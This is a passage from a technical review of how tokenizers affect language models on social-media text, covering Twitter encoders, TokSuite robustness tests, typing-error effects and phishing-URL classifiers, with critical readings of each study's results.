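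DeLucia and colleagues then tested Bernice and other models on three sets of tasks. The first, TweetEval, has seven tasks in English, including irony and emotion. The other two cover sentiment in eight languages and hate speech in nine. Scores are out of 100 and mostly macro-F1.

| Model | Text the model learned from | Text the tokenizer learned from | TweetEval | Sentiment | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
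| BERTweet | 850 million English tweets | Tweets | 67.9 | – | – |
| Bernice | 2.5 billion tweets | Tweets | 64.8 | 70.3 | 76.2 |
| TwHIN-BERT-MLM | 7 billion tweets | Web pages | 64.8 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| TwHIN-BERT | 7 billion tweets, plus data on how users interact | Web pages | 63.1 | 67.5 | 74.3 |
| XLM-T | Web pages, then 198 million tweets | Web pages | 64.4 | 67.7 | 74.5 |
| XLM-R | Web pages | Web pages | 57.6 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

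(The paper's summary table appears to swap XLM-R and XLM-T in the last two columns. The figures here match its results for individual languages.)

Bernice has the best averages in the two multilingual columns, but it differs from the other models in more than its tokenizer. XLM-R and XLM-T use the same tokenizer and so split every hashtag identically, but XLM-T's additional training on tweets raised the TweetEval score by 6.8 points. BERTweet and Bernice both have tokenizers built from tweets, and BERTweet does better in English, probably because it concentrates on one language.

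Comparing Bernice with TwHIN-BERT-MLM gives the best evidence of the tokenizer's effect. Both were trained only on tweets, by predicting hidden tokens, but TwHIN-BERT-MLM uses XLM-R's tokenizer. They tie on TweetEval, while Bernice leads by 2.2 points on sentiment and 2.8 on hate speech despite being trained on fewer tweets. DeLucia and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer could be the reason. However, the models also differ in which tweets they were trained on, how often each language appeared and how long they trained, so we can't tell from the table how much the tokenizer contributed.

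Much of Bernice's lead on hate speech comes from the German dataset, which has only 369 tweets, 54 of them hateful. Bernice scored 86.0 on it, 14 points ahead of XLM-T. Without German, Bernice averages 75.0 and XLM-T 74.9.

Comparisons that vary only the tokenizer tend to find smaller differences. On tasks that depend on variation in language, for example, Wegmann and colleagues got an average score of 63.4 with a tokenizer trained on tweets and 62.8 with one trained on Wikipedia.

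### New names in posts

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and labelling each one as a person, place, company or other type. It should be more sensitive to fragmentation than judging the tone of a whole post, because the answer depends on particular words, many of them rare. WNUT-17, a set of posts, tests named-entity recognition on new and emerging names.

In *BERTweet*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) tested their Twitter model on WNUT-17 and an earlier set, WNUT-16. They compared it with XLM-R and with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

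| Model | Size | WNUT-16 | WNUT-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Base | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| XLM-R | Base | 49.9 | 53.5 |
| BERTweet | Base | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| RoBERTa | Large | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| XLM-R | Large | 55.8 | 57.1 |

BERTweet beat RoBERTa of the same size by 4.3 points on WNUT-17. Both its tokenizer and its training text came from Twitter, so, as with Bernice, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tokenizer. The larger models did slightly better than BERTweet without a Twitter tokenizer or Twitter training text. A bigger model can therefore make up for any accuracy lost to a general-purpose tokenizer, though all the scores are low.

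These models label each name using only the hidden state of its first token. For a name split as gr|ie|zman|n, the classifier would predict the label from the hidden state of "gr". This can work because, in an encoder, that state can include information from the later pieces. But if the layers combine the pieces badly, the classifier has no other input.

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced slang and misspellings with dictionary forms, which are more likely to have their own tokens. On WNUT-17, this changed the five models' scores by between −0.9 and +0.4 points, and BERTweet lost the most. The original spellings apparently contained useful information. The test doesn't show much about names, since a dictionary of common misspellings can't correct a name coined after it was compiled.

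New words on Twitter also tend to have fewer recognizable parts than new words in print. In *From sunblock to softblock*, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026) took new words from 260 million tweets and from books, newspapers and magazines, and sorted them by how they were formed. A word could belong to more than one group.

| How the word was formed | Published writing | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
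| Joining whole words ("laptop") | 45% | 19% |
| Adding a prefix or suffix ("wellness") | 29% | 20% |
| Abbreviating ("incel") | 6% | 20% |
| Blending parts of words ("camcorder") | 4% | 14% |
| Creative spelling ("5ever") | Under 1% | 13% |

"Laptop" and "wellness" can be split into pieces with useful meanings, but no split of "5ever" is as helpful. Ryskina and colleagues saw the effect in RoBERTa's representations. They averaged the model's final hidden states for each word over hundreds of sentences and looked for the most similar words. The nearest neighbours of "smol", an affectionate spelling of "small", were "smthin", "smtimes" and "smoooooth". Words with a related meaning, such as "cute", were further away.

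Ryskina and colleagues blame RoBERTa's tokenizer for cutting such words into too many pieces. The neighbours' shared spelling supports this, but RoBERTa was trained mostly on books, news and web pages, where "smol" may be too rare for the model to learn its meaning.

### Tests of current models

Encoders are still competitive on some social-media tasks. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) compared ways of classifying tweets written by members of the US Congress, and *BERTweet*'s model gave the best and most consistent results. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025), encoders substantially outperformed large language models at finding mentions of the effects of opioid use in social-media posts. The encoders were trained on examples of the task, which may matter more than how either kind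 of model splits words.

*Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026) found that an encoder recognized names better than a large language model overall, but worse on the hardest tweets. Using the large model only for those tweets improved the combined score.

In *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 large models to define 4,759 recent Chinese expressions, many of them from the internet. Examples include "yyds", the Latin-letter initials of a Chinese phrase meaning "forever legendary", and "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud in Chinese. The best of the 18, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7% of the expressions correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9%.

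The differences between models in that test suggest that knowledge matters a great deal. Three Qwen3 models received the same tokens, because they share a tokenizer, but scored 23.5%, 29.4% and 35.3%, in order of size. On abbreviations like "yyds", Kimi-K2.5 scored 76.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 47.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to familiarity with Chinese conventions, but the two models also have different tokenizers.

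Korean results are similar. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,785 new words from news articles, and average scores on most tasks were between 30 and 50 out of 100. Most of the models came out after most of the words had appeared, so their training data could have included the words, but Lee and colleagues suggest that the words were too rare to learn well. The list excludes proper nouns and expressions used only within particular groups, so it omits much social-media vocabulary.

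*Think Before You Link* (2026) tested how well a model could match names and other expressions in a text to the right encyclopedia entries. The model made errors on 31.1% of rare entries and 8.4% of the others. Rare names usually split into more tokens, but the model also knows less about them, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to splitting.

Two studies examine tokenization more directly, though neither tests accuracy on posts. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) measured how well models match a name in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi, with the same name in Latin letters. Names with more tokens were harder to recognize, but token count alone didn't determine whether a model matched them. Of 159 names with 11 or 12 tokens, a Qwen model matched 36. Llama and Gemma models split the names into little more than half as many tokens as Qwen but had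 about as much trouble with Devanagari.

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compared people's names that are a single token with similar names that split into a few tokens. It measured how strongly eight models' internal representations of each name were associated with ideas such as competence or trustworthiness. Whole and split names often differed, but the size and even the direction of the difference depended on the model and the task.

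These studies show that models still struggle with new and rare words, but not how much of the difficulty comes from tokenization. None of them compares a current model's accuracy on the same posts with names kept whole and with names split.

### Why there is so little evidence on handles and links

The Twitter experiments mostly leave out the strings that split into the most pieces. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues replaced every handle with "@USER" and every link with "URL" before training. BERTweet and Bernice use similar placeholders, each a single token.

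In the example post from the first section, "thanks @marlowfenn for the great #sourdoughsunday tips loafly.example/r7", the handle took five tokens and the link eight. Replacing each with a one-token placeholder shrinks the post from 22 tokens to 11 and lowers its fertility from 2.75 to about 1.4. Only the hashtag still splits.

Placeholders suit many classifiers, since the tone of a post seldom depends on the exact letters of a link. They also protect users' privacy. But they hide any difference between a handle that was common in the model's training data, such as a famous company's, and one that never appeared there.

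Some tests avoid the problem in another way. Nguyen and colleagues used one dataset in which every word has a grammatical label, with special labels for handles, hashtags and links. Simple rules can identify these strings perfectly, so the researchers used rules to label them for every model. The scores therefore don't show whether a model can recognize a handle from its pieces, let alone tell one user from another.

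## How much of the loss comes from the tokenizer itself?

Comparing Twitter models with general-purpose ones can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, so some researchers have trained sets of models that are nearly identical except for the tokenizer. In these experiments, unusual spelling and formatting hurt every model, and the differences between tokenizers are mostly small compared with that loss.

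### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with about one billion parameters each, not counting the embeddings. They took the tokenizers from existing models, including GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT. One of them, from Google's ByT5, splits text into bytes.

Every model had the same architecture and trained on the same documents in the same order, each for about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. If two vocabularies shared a token, both models started with the same random embedding for it.

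The researchers then wrote 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", and kept only those that most of the models could answer. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them as real users might, for example by adding typing errors, typing Turkish as if on an English keyboard, and replacing a country's name with its flag. With some extra arithmetic and science questions, the test has 4,941 items. The main measure is again the relative drop in accuracy, written here as a fraction, so 0.25 means a model lost a quarter of its original accuracy.

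The table shows ten of the 14 tokenizers, with fertility averaged over the five languages.

| Tokenizer | Tokens in vocabulary | Fertility | Accuracy on original questions | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 5.8 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 4.4 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 3.2 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 2.9 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
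| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 1.8 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The drops range from 0.17 to 0.27, and those for the four tokenizers not shown fall within that range. Noise such as typing and scanning errors caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages.

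TokenMonster, which has a small vocabulary built only from English text, has the smallest drop. It looks ahead in the text before splitting it, and unlike GPT-2's tokenizer, it treats "hello" the same way with or without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result, but they did not test it separately.

TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, 0.76 compared with an average of 0.84. Multiplying each accuracy by the share that survives roughly estimates accuracy on altered text, about 0.63 for TokenMonster (0.76 × 0.83) and 0.64 for the average model (0.84 × 0.76). So the model with the most robust tokenizer probably didn't answer more altered questions correctly, and lost less mainly because it started with lower accuracy.

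### What hurts every model

Several of the English alterations resemble how people write on social media. The byte model is a useful comparison because it has no whole-word tokens for an alteration to break up. If fragmentation caused most of the loss, the byte model should lose much less than the other models.

| Change to the English questions | Average relative drop, all 14 models | Smallest and largest | Byte model |
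|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 0.11 | 0.03–0.28 | 0.06 |
| Typing errors | 0.15 | 0.08–0.24 | 0.17 |
| Words run together without spaces | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.18 |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 0.21 | 0.08–0.36 | 0.11 |
| Emoji in place of words | 0.24 | 0.11–0.33 | 0.32 |
| Abbreviations | 0.26 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.28 |
| Letters in a decorative script | 0.59 | 0.02–0.71 | 0.58 |
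| A space between every letter | 0.64 | 0.53–0.72 | 0.69 |

The byte model did better than the others on repeated letters and look-alike letters, but about the same or worse on everything else. When words were run together, the change most like a hashtag, the byte model lost 0.18 and the average model lost 0.17. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar text itself. The comparison isn't perfect, because the byte model was trained on less text than the others.

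Decorative letters show how much one rule in a tokenizer can matter. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes script, circled and double-struck versions of the alphabet, which some people use to make a name or post stand out. A tokenizer treats them as unrelated to ordinary letters. In the main results, this styling lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.53, more than any other type of change.

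XGLM's tokenizer lost only 0.11, because it converts most styled letters to ordinary ones before it splits the text. The drawback of this step, called normalization, is that the model can't detect the original styling or produce those styled letters. Normalization also explains XGLM's good position in the first table. Without the styling results, its average drop would be about 0.23, larger than that of most other tokenizers.

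Emoji offer a rare way to measure how much unknown tokens reduce performance. Replacing "Japan" with the Japanese flag made XGLM's and mBERT's tokenizers produce an unknown token, so nothing in the question identified the country. The models using these tokenizers dropped by 0.33 and 0.29 on emoji questions. The model using Aya's tokenizer, which has a single token for the flag, had the smallest drop, 0.11. But the byte model, which received the complete emoji, still dropped by 0.32, apparently because it hadn't learned what the bytes meant.

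### Chance, training text and model size

Most of the differences between these tokenizers may be due to chance. The English part of the test spreads about 1,200 items over 42 kinds of change, fewer than 30 items each, so a single answer can move the score for one kind by more than three percentage points. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different random starting values and got average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Thirteen of the 14 tokenizers have average drops between 0.22 and 0.27, and only TokenMonster is clearly outside the range that chance might produce.

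The models were also trained on different amounts of text. The researchers gave each one the same number of tokens, which covers less text when the tokenizer splits words into more pieces. The model with ByT5's tokenizer was trained on 100 gigabytes, and the one with XGLM's on 477. Companies usually budget training by tokens too, but some of the low accuracy of heavily splitting tokenizers may come from training on less text.

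To check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on identical text instead of equal numbers of tokens. The drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.23 for Llama 3.2, from 0.26 to 0.24 for Gemma 2 and from 0.26 to 0.25 for Qwen 3, but grew from 0.22 to 0.24 for Comma. They take this as evidence that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness, which seems right for the overall size of the drops. But Comma lost its lead and the four models ended up almost equal, so the order of the tokenizers isn't very stable.

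They also trained the Llama 3.2 version at three sizes.

| Parameters | Accuracy on original questions | Average relative drop | Drop from noise, English | Drop from noise, other languages | Drop from Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 1 billion | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size. The average and the styling results fit that conclusion, but the noise results don't, because the largest model lost about half as much as the smallest. Noise includes the typing errors that are common in posts.

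Results from models that companies have released cast more doubt on how much of the loss comes from the tokenizer. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base had an average drop of 0.11, while the *TokSuite* model with the same tokenizer had a drop of 0.26. Their accuracy on the original questions was almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. Alibaba's model is larger, but its version with 1.7 billion parameters also had a smaller drop than the *TokSuite* model, at 0.17.

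Two models with the same tokenizer can therefore differ by 0.15, more than the 0.10 between the best and worst tokenizers in the controlled experiment. The released models had far more training and different data, so we can't tell which of these helped. Altıntaş and colleagues call the improvement modest and describe the tokenizer as the dominant factor. Based on their figures, training seems to matter at least as much for a fully trained model.

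### Changing one setting at a time

Ready-made tokenizers differ in several ways at once, so *TokSuite* can't show whether vocabulary size, the pre-tokenizer or the tokenizer-training corpus is responsible for a result. Wegmann and colleagues varied these separately. For each BPE tokenizer, they trained a new BERT model with 110 million parameters on the same mixture of text. Each model took less than 15 hours to train on a GPU.

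They tested the models on two kinds of task. Meaning tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, should have the same answer however the text is spelled. Style tasks depend on the form of the text, such as deciding whether the same person wrote two passages or what kind of grammatical error a learner made. The scores below are averages out of 100.

| Setting | Meaning tasks | Style tasks |
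|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer trained on medical abstracts | 76.1 | 63.0 |
| Tokenizer trained on Wikipedia | 76.1 | 62.8 |
| Tokenizer trained on Twitter | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| Vocabulary of 4,000 | 76.0 | 61.9 |
| Vocabulary of 32,000 | 76.6 | 63.2 |
| Vocabulary of 64,000 | 76.3 | 63.6 |
| Vocabulary of 128,000 | 76.1 | 63.1 |
| No pre-tokenizer | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Pre-tokenizer that makes every space a separate token | 75.7 | 61.4 |
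| Llama 3's pre-tokenizer | 76.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2's pre-tokenizer | 76.6 | 63.2 |

Models scored almost the same on meaning tasks whether their tokenizer had learned its vocabulary from tweets or from an encyclopedia, even though the two tokenizers split words such as "lmao" and "precursor" differently. But the tasks contain little slang, and all the models were trained on the same text, which included Reddit. A model can apparently learn a word about as well from pieces as from a single token if it sees the word often enough.

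The pre-tokenizer had the largest effect, but mainly because one of the options was to have none. Having none lowered scores on meaning tasks by 8.3 points compared with GPT-2's rules. Without a pre-tokenizer, BPE fills part of the vocabulary with strings that join the end of one word to the start of the next. Among pre-tokenizers that developers might choose in practice, such as GPT-2's and Llama 3's, scores differed by less than one point.

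Those small differences may still have a pattern. Llama 3's pre-tokenizer did slightly better on style tasks, and GPT-2's did slightly better on meaning tasks. GPT-2's rules split "y'all" into y|'|all, while Llama 3's allow y|'all, which keeps the apostrophe with the letters and preserves a clue to how someone writes. GPT-2's stricter rules leave more of the vocabulary for plain words.

These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the final version, published that July, Wegmann and colleagues also say that the pre-tokenizer had the biggest overall effect and that the best tokenizer depends on the type of task.

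### What a typing error does to the tokens

A typo can change far more of the input for a model than for a reader, because BPE and WordPiece may split the whole word differently. Altıntaş and colleagues list how their tokenizers split "doctor" and the misspelling "doctro". The last column counts the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other.

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" | Token changes |
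|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct · ro | 2 |
| mBERT | doctor | doc · ##tro | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do · ct · ro | 3 |
| Comma | do · ctor | doc · tro | 2 |
| ByT5 | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o | 2 |

In the first four rows, the two spellings have no token in common. The byte model also needs two changes, but four of its six tokens stay the same.

The toy BPE tokenizer from earlier shows why this happens. It splits "newest" into new|est. If someone types "newset", e and s are in the wrong order for the tokenizer's first merge, so the second merge can't happen either, and the result is new|s|e|t.

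In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect on a large scale. They damaged English text in two main ways, either replacing a share of the characters with random ones or deleting the same share of the words. They then counted the token changes, as in the table above, and divided by the number of tokens in the original text.

At a 10% rate, deleting words gave a figure of 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the tokenizer, while replacing characters gave 0.66 to 0.86. Replacing characters therefore disturbed the tokens about six to ten times as much as deleting words. At higher rates, the ratio fell towards four.

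Much of that ratio arises because character errors affect more words. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% chance of containing at least one error, while deleting 10% of words affects only 10% of them. The gap is smaller for a single edit. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

Character errors also reduce accuracy more than missing words do. Tao and colleagues tested how closely nine sentence-embedding models matched human judgements of sentence similarity. The models kept 87% to 89% of their original scores with 10% of the words missing, but only 51% to 63% with 10% of the characters replaced. When the errors were in search queries, the models kept 92% to 97% of their scores after losing words and 56% to 77% after character errors.

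The models also differed more from one another under character errors, and Tao and colleagues attribute this to the models' tokenizers. The variation between models was 14.2% of the average across all models, but between 5.6% and 8.6% within groups that shared a tokenizer. Models that share a tokenizer often share an architecture and a training method too, which weakens this evidence.

A better test varied the errors and kept the models the same. The researchers replaced the same number of characters each time, but either scattered the replacements or grouped them into blocks of up to 12 characters. Grouped errors affected fewer words, so the token disturbance fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This links the variation between models to how much the tokens change, although grouping also leaves more words readable.

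The damage depends on more than how much the tokens change. When Tao and colleagues compared errors that changed the tokens by the same amount, deleting words moved a sentence's representation about three times as far as changing characters. This is probably because "doct" and "ro" still contain some evidence of the word "doctor", while deleting the word leaves none.

### How much of the damage from typing errors is fragmentation?

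Typing errors were a problem for language models before subword tokenizers became standard, and for models without them. Belinkov and Bisk reported in 2018 that misspelled and scrambled words lowered the scores of translation systems that read text one character at a time by tens of points. Tokenization therefore can't be the only cause, but three of the newer experiments allow rough estimates of its share of the loss.

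Tao and colleagues trained a character-level model, CANINE, with the same final training method as three subword models. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE lost 30% of its score and the subword models lost an average of 47%, so reading characters avoided about a third of the loss. CANINE also had different earlier training, which may explain part of the difference.

Wegmann and colleagues kept the model and its training text fixed and varied only the vocabulary size. They added artificial spelling errors to the meaning tasks.

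| Vocabulary size | Original text | Text with spelling errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 13.3 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 12.9 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 14.0 |

A vocabulary of 500 tokens splits most words into very short pieces, so a spelling error changes the split less. This vocabulary lost half as many points to misspelling as the vocabulary of 128,000, and it had the best score on misspelled text but the worst on correct text. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, a range that covers many models in use, the loss from misspelling barely changes.

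*TokSuite* suggests that the tokenizer accounts for a smaller share of the loss. Its byte model lost 0.14 to noise in English, almost the same as the average model's 0.15. In the other languages, the byte model lost 0.18 and the average model lost 0.21.

The estimates therefore range from almost nothing to about half of the loss, probably because the tests differ. *TokSuite* puts realistic errors into short, easy questions, where a model can often guess the intended word. Tao and colleagues replaced one character in ten at random, which is many more errors than most people make when typing. The lower estimates seem more likely for ordinary posts in English, though none of these tests used real posts with their handles and links.

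Errors can do more damage in languages with long, complex words or fewer tokens of their own. In Turkish, moving one space turns "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into "güns ayısı". mBERT's tokenizer splits the correct phrase into gün|sayısı and the faulty one into gün|##s|ay|##ısı. The faulty split loses the token "sayısı" and introduces "ay", which is Turkish for "moon".

### Does fertility predict accuracy?

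The controlled experiments don't support the idea that fragmentation is the main cause of errors. If it were, a tokenizer with lower fertility should give a more accurate model, but Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between fertility and results on their test. They also cite two 2024 studies that trained tokenizers from scratch and found that compression was an unreliable guide to accuracy.

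Some of their own models are clear counterexamples. GPT-2's tokenizer has a fertility of 3.2 over the five languages and Llama 3.2's has 1.8, but the models using them had nearly the same relative drop (0.25 and 0.26). On the original questions, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer scored 0.84 and the one with Llama 3.2's scored 0.87. The models using the two tokenizers with the highest fertility, ByT5's and TokenMonster's, were the least accurate on the original questions. But those models were also trained on the least text, so fertility may have lowered accuracy only by reducing how much text fit in the token budget.

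Wegmann and colleagues compared the number of tokens each tokenizer produced with the accuracy of the resulting model, and found that the relationship depends on the task. More tokens went with lower accuracy on meaning tasks (correlation −0.45) but higher accuracy on style tasks (+0.37).

One reason may be that short pieces reveal how a word is spelled. A tokenizer might keep "doing" whole but split "doin" into do|in. The split makes the meaning slightly harder to recover but exposes the dropped g, which helps identify the writer. Splitting could therefore help a classifier that looks for a user's writing habits, even if it would hurt one that classifies topics.

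Even on meaning tasks, the correlation of −0.45 is moderate. Squaring it gives 0.20, so the number of tokens accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Wegmann and colleagues predicted accuracy much better by training logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the tokens themselves. Its accuracy correlated at 0.86 with BERT's on both kinds of task. Unlike a token count, this method uses the task's correct answers, so it can detect whether a tokenizer's pieces are useful for that task.

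Fertility also doesn't measure the effect of errors that leave the number of tokens unchanged. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of their 14 models got the answer wrong, although both words are single tokens. A misspelling can also be split better than the correct word, even with the same number of tokens. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits the correct Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") into sa|atte|ki, but splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into saat|de|ki, which keeps the root "saat" whole.

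Fertility is more informative for comparing texts under the same tokenizer. Ghosh and Jyothi made this kind of comparison when they found that questions with more tokens per word were more fragile. A post with high fertility contains strings that were rare in the tokenizer's training corpus, and the model has often seen little of such text too.

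## What goes wrong when models read or write URLs?

Changing one character in a URL's domain name can lead to a different owner's website, and changing one later in the address often breaks the link. Classifiers that look for dangerous links have to detect these differences, even though most of them read tokens rather than characters. Generative models write links one token at a time and have to get every token right.

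### How a phishing classifier reads an address

Phishing pages imitate a bank or another service to steal passwords and payment details. Browsers check addresses against lists of known phishing pages, but new pages appear too quickly for the lists to stay current. So researchers have built classifiers that use only the text of an address, which is faster than opening the page.

Older classifiers split URLs at slashes, dashes and dots and treated each resulting string as a unit, according to the survey *From Past to Present* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Such a classifier treats "bankofamerica" and "bankofcanada" as unrelated. *URLTran* (Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues, 2021), a study of phishing detection at Microsoft, points out that subwords can link the two. It also shows how BERT's tokenizer splits the address of a bank's login page.

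| Part of the address | BERT's tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| secure. | secure · . | 2 |
| bankofamerica | bank · ##of · ##ame · ##rica | 4 |
| .com/ | . · com · / | 3 |
| login/ | log · ##in · / | 3 |
| sign-in/ | sign · - · in · / | 4 |
| signOnV2Screen | sign · ##on · ##v · ##2 · ##screen | 5 |
| .go | . · go | 2 |

The address takes 23 tokens, and several are useful. "Bank" connects the address with those of other banks, and "log", "##in" and "sign" suggest a login page. But phishing pages that imitate banks often contain the same tokens, so a classifier also has to learn which combinations are suspicious.

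A lookalike spelling removes some of these clues. If one letter of "bank" is different, WordPiece has to use other pieces, as it does with typing errors. A person still sees the resemblance to the real name, but the classifier may receive none of the real name's tokens, which leaves it little evidence of which bank the address imitates. The odd pieces can still be a warning sign, because large companies' names rarely split that way.

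A domain's owner can put almost any text in a subdomain, the part before the main domain name, such as "secure" in the table. Random text there adds many short tokens. A familiar name keeps its usual tokens but doesn't identify the site's owner, so the classifier must consider where the name appears in the address.

People can also alter spellings to mislead text classifiers. When Maneriker and colleagues added altered addresses to their test, their best classifier found far fewer phishing pages. It recovered after they trained it on similar examples, without any change to the tokenizer.

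### What the choice of tokenizer changed

For the main comparison, the researchers used addresses that people visited with Microsoft's Edge and Internet Explorer browsers in the summer of 2019. The training set had about one million addresses, and the test set had 8,742 phishing addresses and 1,775,413 harmless ones.

They compared the classifiers at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which allows about 178 false alarms on this test set. The rate has to be very low because only about one address in 50,000 is used for phishing. A billion addresses would include about 20,000 phishing addresses, and a classifier that caught 86.8% of them would find about 17,360. At that false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 100,000 harmless addresses, nearly six for every phishing address it found.

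| Classifier | What it reads | Phishing addresses found |
|---|---|---|
| Texception | Characters and words | 52.2% |
| URLNet | Characters and words | 71.2% |
| Small transformer trained only on URLs | BPE tokens learned from URLs | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa | BPE tokens learned from general text | 82.1% |
| BERT | WordPiece tokens learned from general text | 86.8% |

A small transformer with a tokenizer built for URLs did slightly worse here than RoBERTa and clearly worse than BERT, even though BERT's uncased tokenizer discards capital letters. But BERT and RoBERTa had also trained on billions of words of ordinary text, while the small transformer was trained only on the URLs in the training set. That extra training may have outweighed any benefit from the URL tokenizer.

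The two classifiers that read characters came last, so character input alone was not enough for good results either. Both are convolutional networks, an older design that detects short patterns, and both lacked BERT's pretraining.

Maneriker and colleagues tested the tokenizer more fairly, by varying it among transformers trained only on URLs. They tried vocabularies of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, built from either characters or bytes. Small byte-based vocabularies tended to do best overall, but the difference was not significant at the 0.01% false-alarm rate. They tested only 15 random combinations of settings, which also varied the number of layers and the maximum length, so they could have missed a small effect.

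### Adding characters to subwords

Newer detectors are designed to combine the strengths of subwords and characters. *URL2Graph++* (Tian, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which BERT reads the address as subwords, while a small convolutional network reads it as characters and can detect patterns such as a digit in the middle of a word. One graph records which tokens tend to occur in the same addresses, and a second does the same for characters. The system then computes a weight for each source of information.

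The researchers measured what each part contributes by testing versions without it. They used a public dataset of 800,000 addresses, half of them malicious.

| Version | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT only | 0.886 | 0.945 |
| BERT and graphs | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| BERT, graphs and characters | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| BERT and graphs, with adjustable weights | 0.920 | 0.983 |
| BERT, graphs and characters, with adjustable weights | 0.949 | 0.994 |

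Adding the character network raised F1 by 0.077 when the system simply joined its parts together and by 0.029 when it could adjust their weights. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 92.8% for the second version, higher than the third version's 91.8%. That figure doesn't fit the second version's precision and recall, which imply about 84% if half of the test addresses were malicious.)

These gains may overstate the value of characters. In the versions without the character network, every item in the graphs started with random numbers. Adding those graphs to BERT lowered its scores when the system simply joined the parts, but raised them when it could adjust the weights. Part of the improvement could come from replacing random numbers with any useful information. The researchers did not test BERT with the character network alone, or with graphs that start from BERT's own token embeddings.

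The advantage also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. With 32,000 training addresses and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the full system found 50.3% of malicious addresses. Llama 2, a general language model that reads only subwords, found 50.7%, and another detector, CGAN, found 70.5%. On addresses with altered domain names, with somewhat more training data and the same false-alarm rate, Llama 2 found 59.2% and the full system found 48.2%. The full system did better at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

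A second detector, CURL-IP, appears to handle altered domain names well, but the test has a serious flaw. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the detector in *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection*. On a set that included altered addresses, CURL-IP classified 94.0% of URLs correctly, compared with 88.1% for TransURL, which combines subwords and characters, and 68.5% for URLBERT, which has its own character tokenizer.

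Unlike the other two, CURL-IP also uses the IP address of the computer that hosts a site. The altered URLs didn't exist, so the researchers made up IP addresses for them. In this dataset, 4,990 of the malicious URLs and none of the harmless ones have IP addresses from ranges that ordinary websites don't use. CURL-IP may therefore have recognized some of the altered URLs by their invented IP addresses rather than their spelling.

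It is also unclear how much character-level information CURL-IP learns. The paper calls its version of BERT character-aware, but the training method it describes compares subword tokens only with other subword tokens. The researchers did not test the system without this training or without the IP addresses.

CURL-IP also flagged all 30 live phishing addresses it was tested on. Twelve of them got past at least one of four other detectors, including one that got past all four. That address contained the name of Allegro, a Polish marketplace, but belonged to a different domain ending in ".shop". The test had no harmless addresses, however, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 30 out of 30.

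### When a prompt ends inside a token

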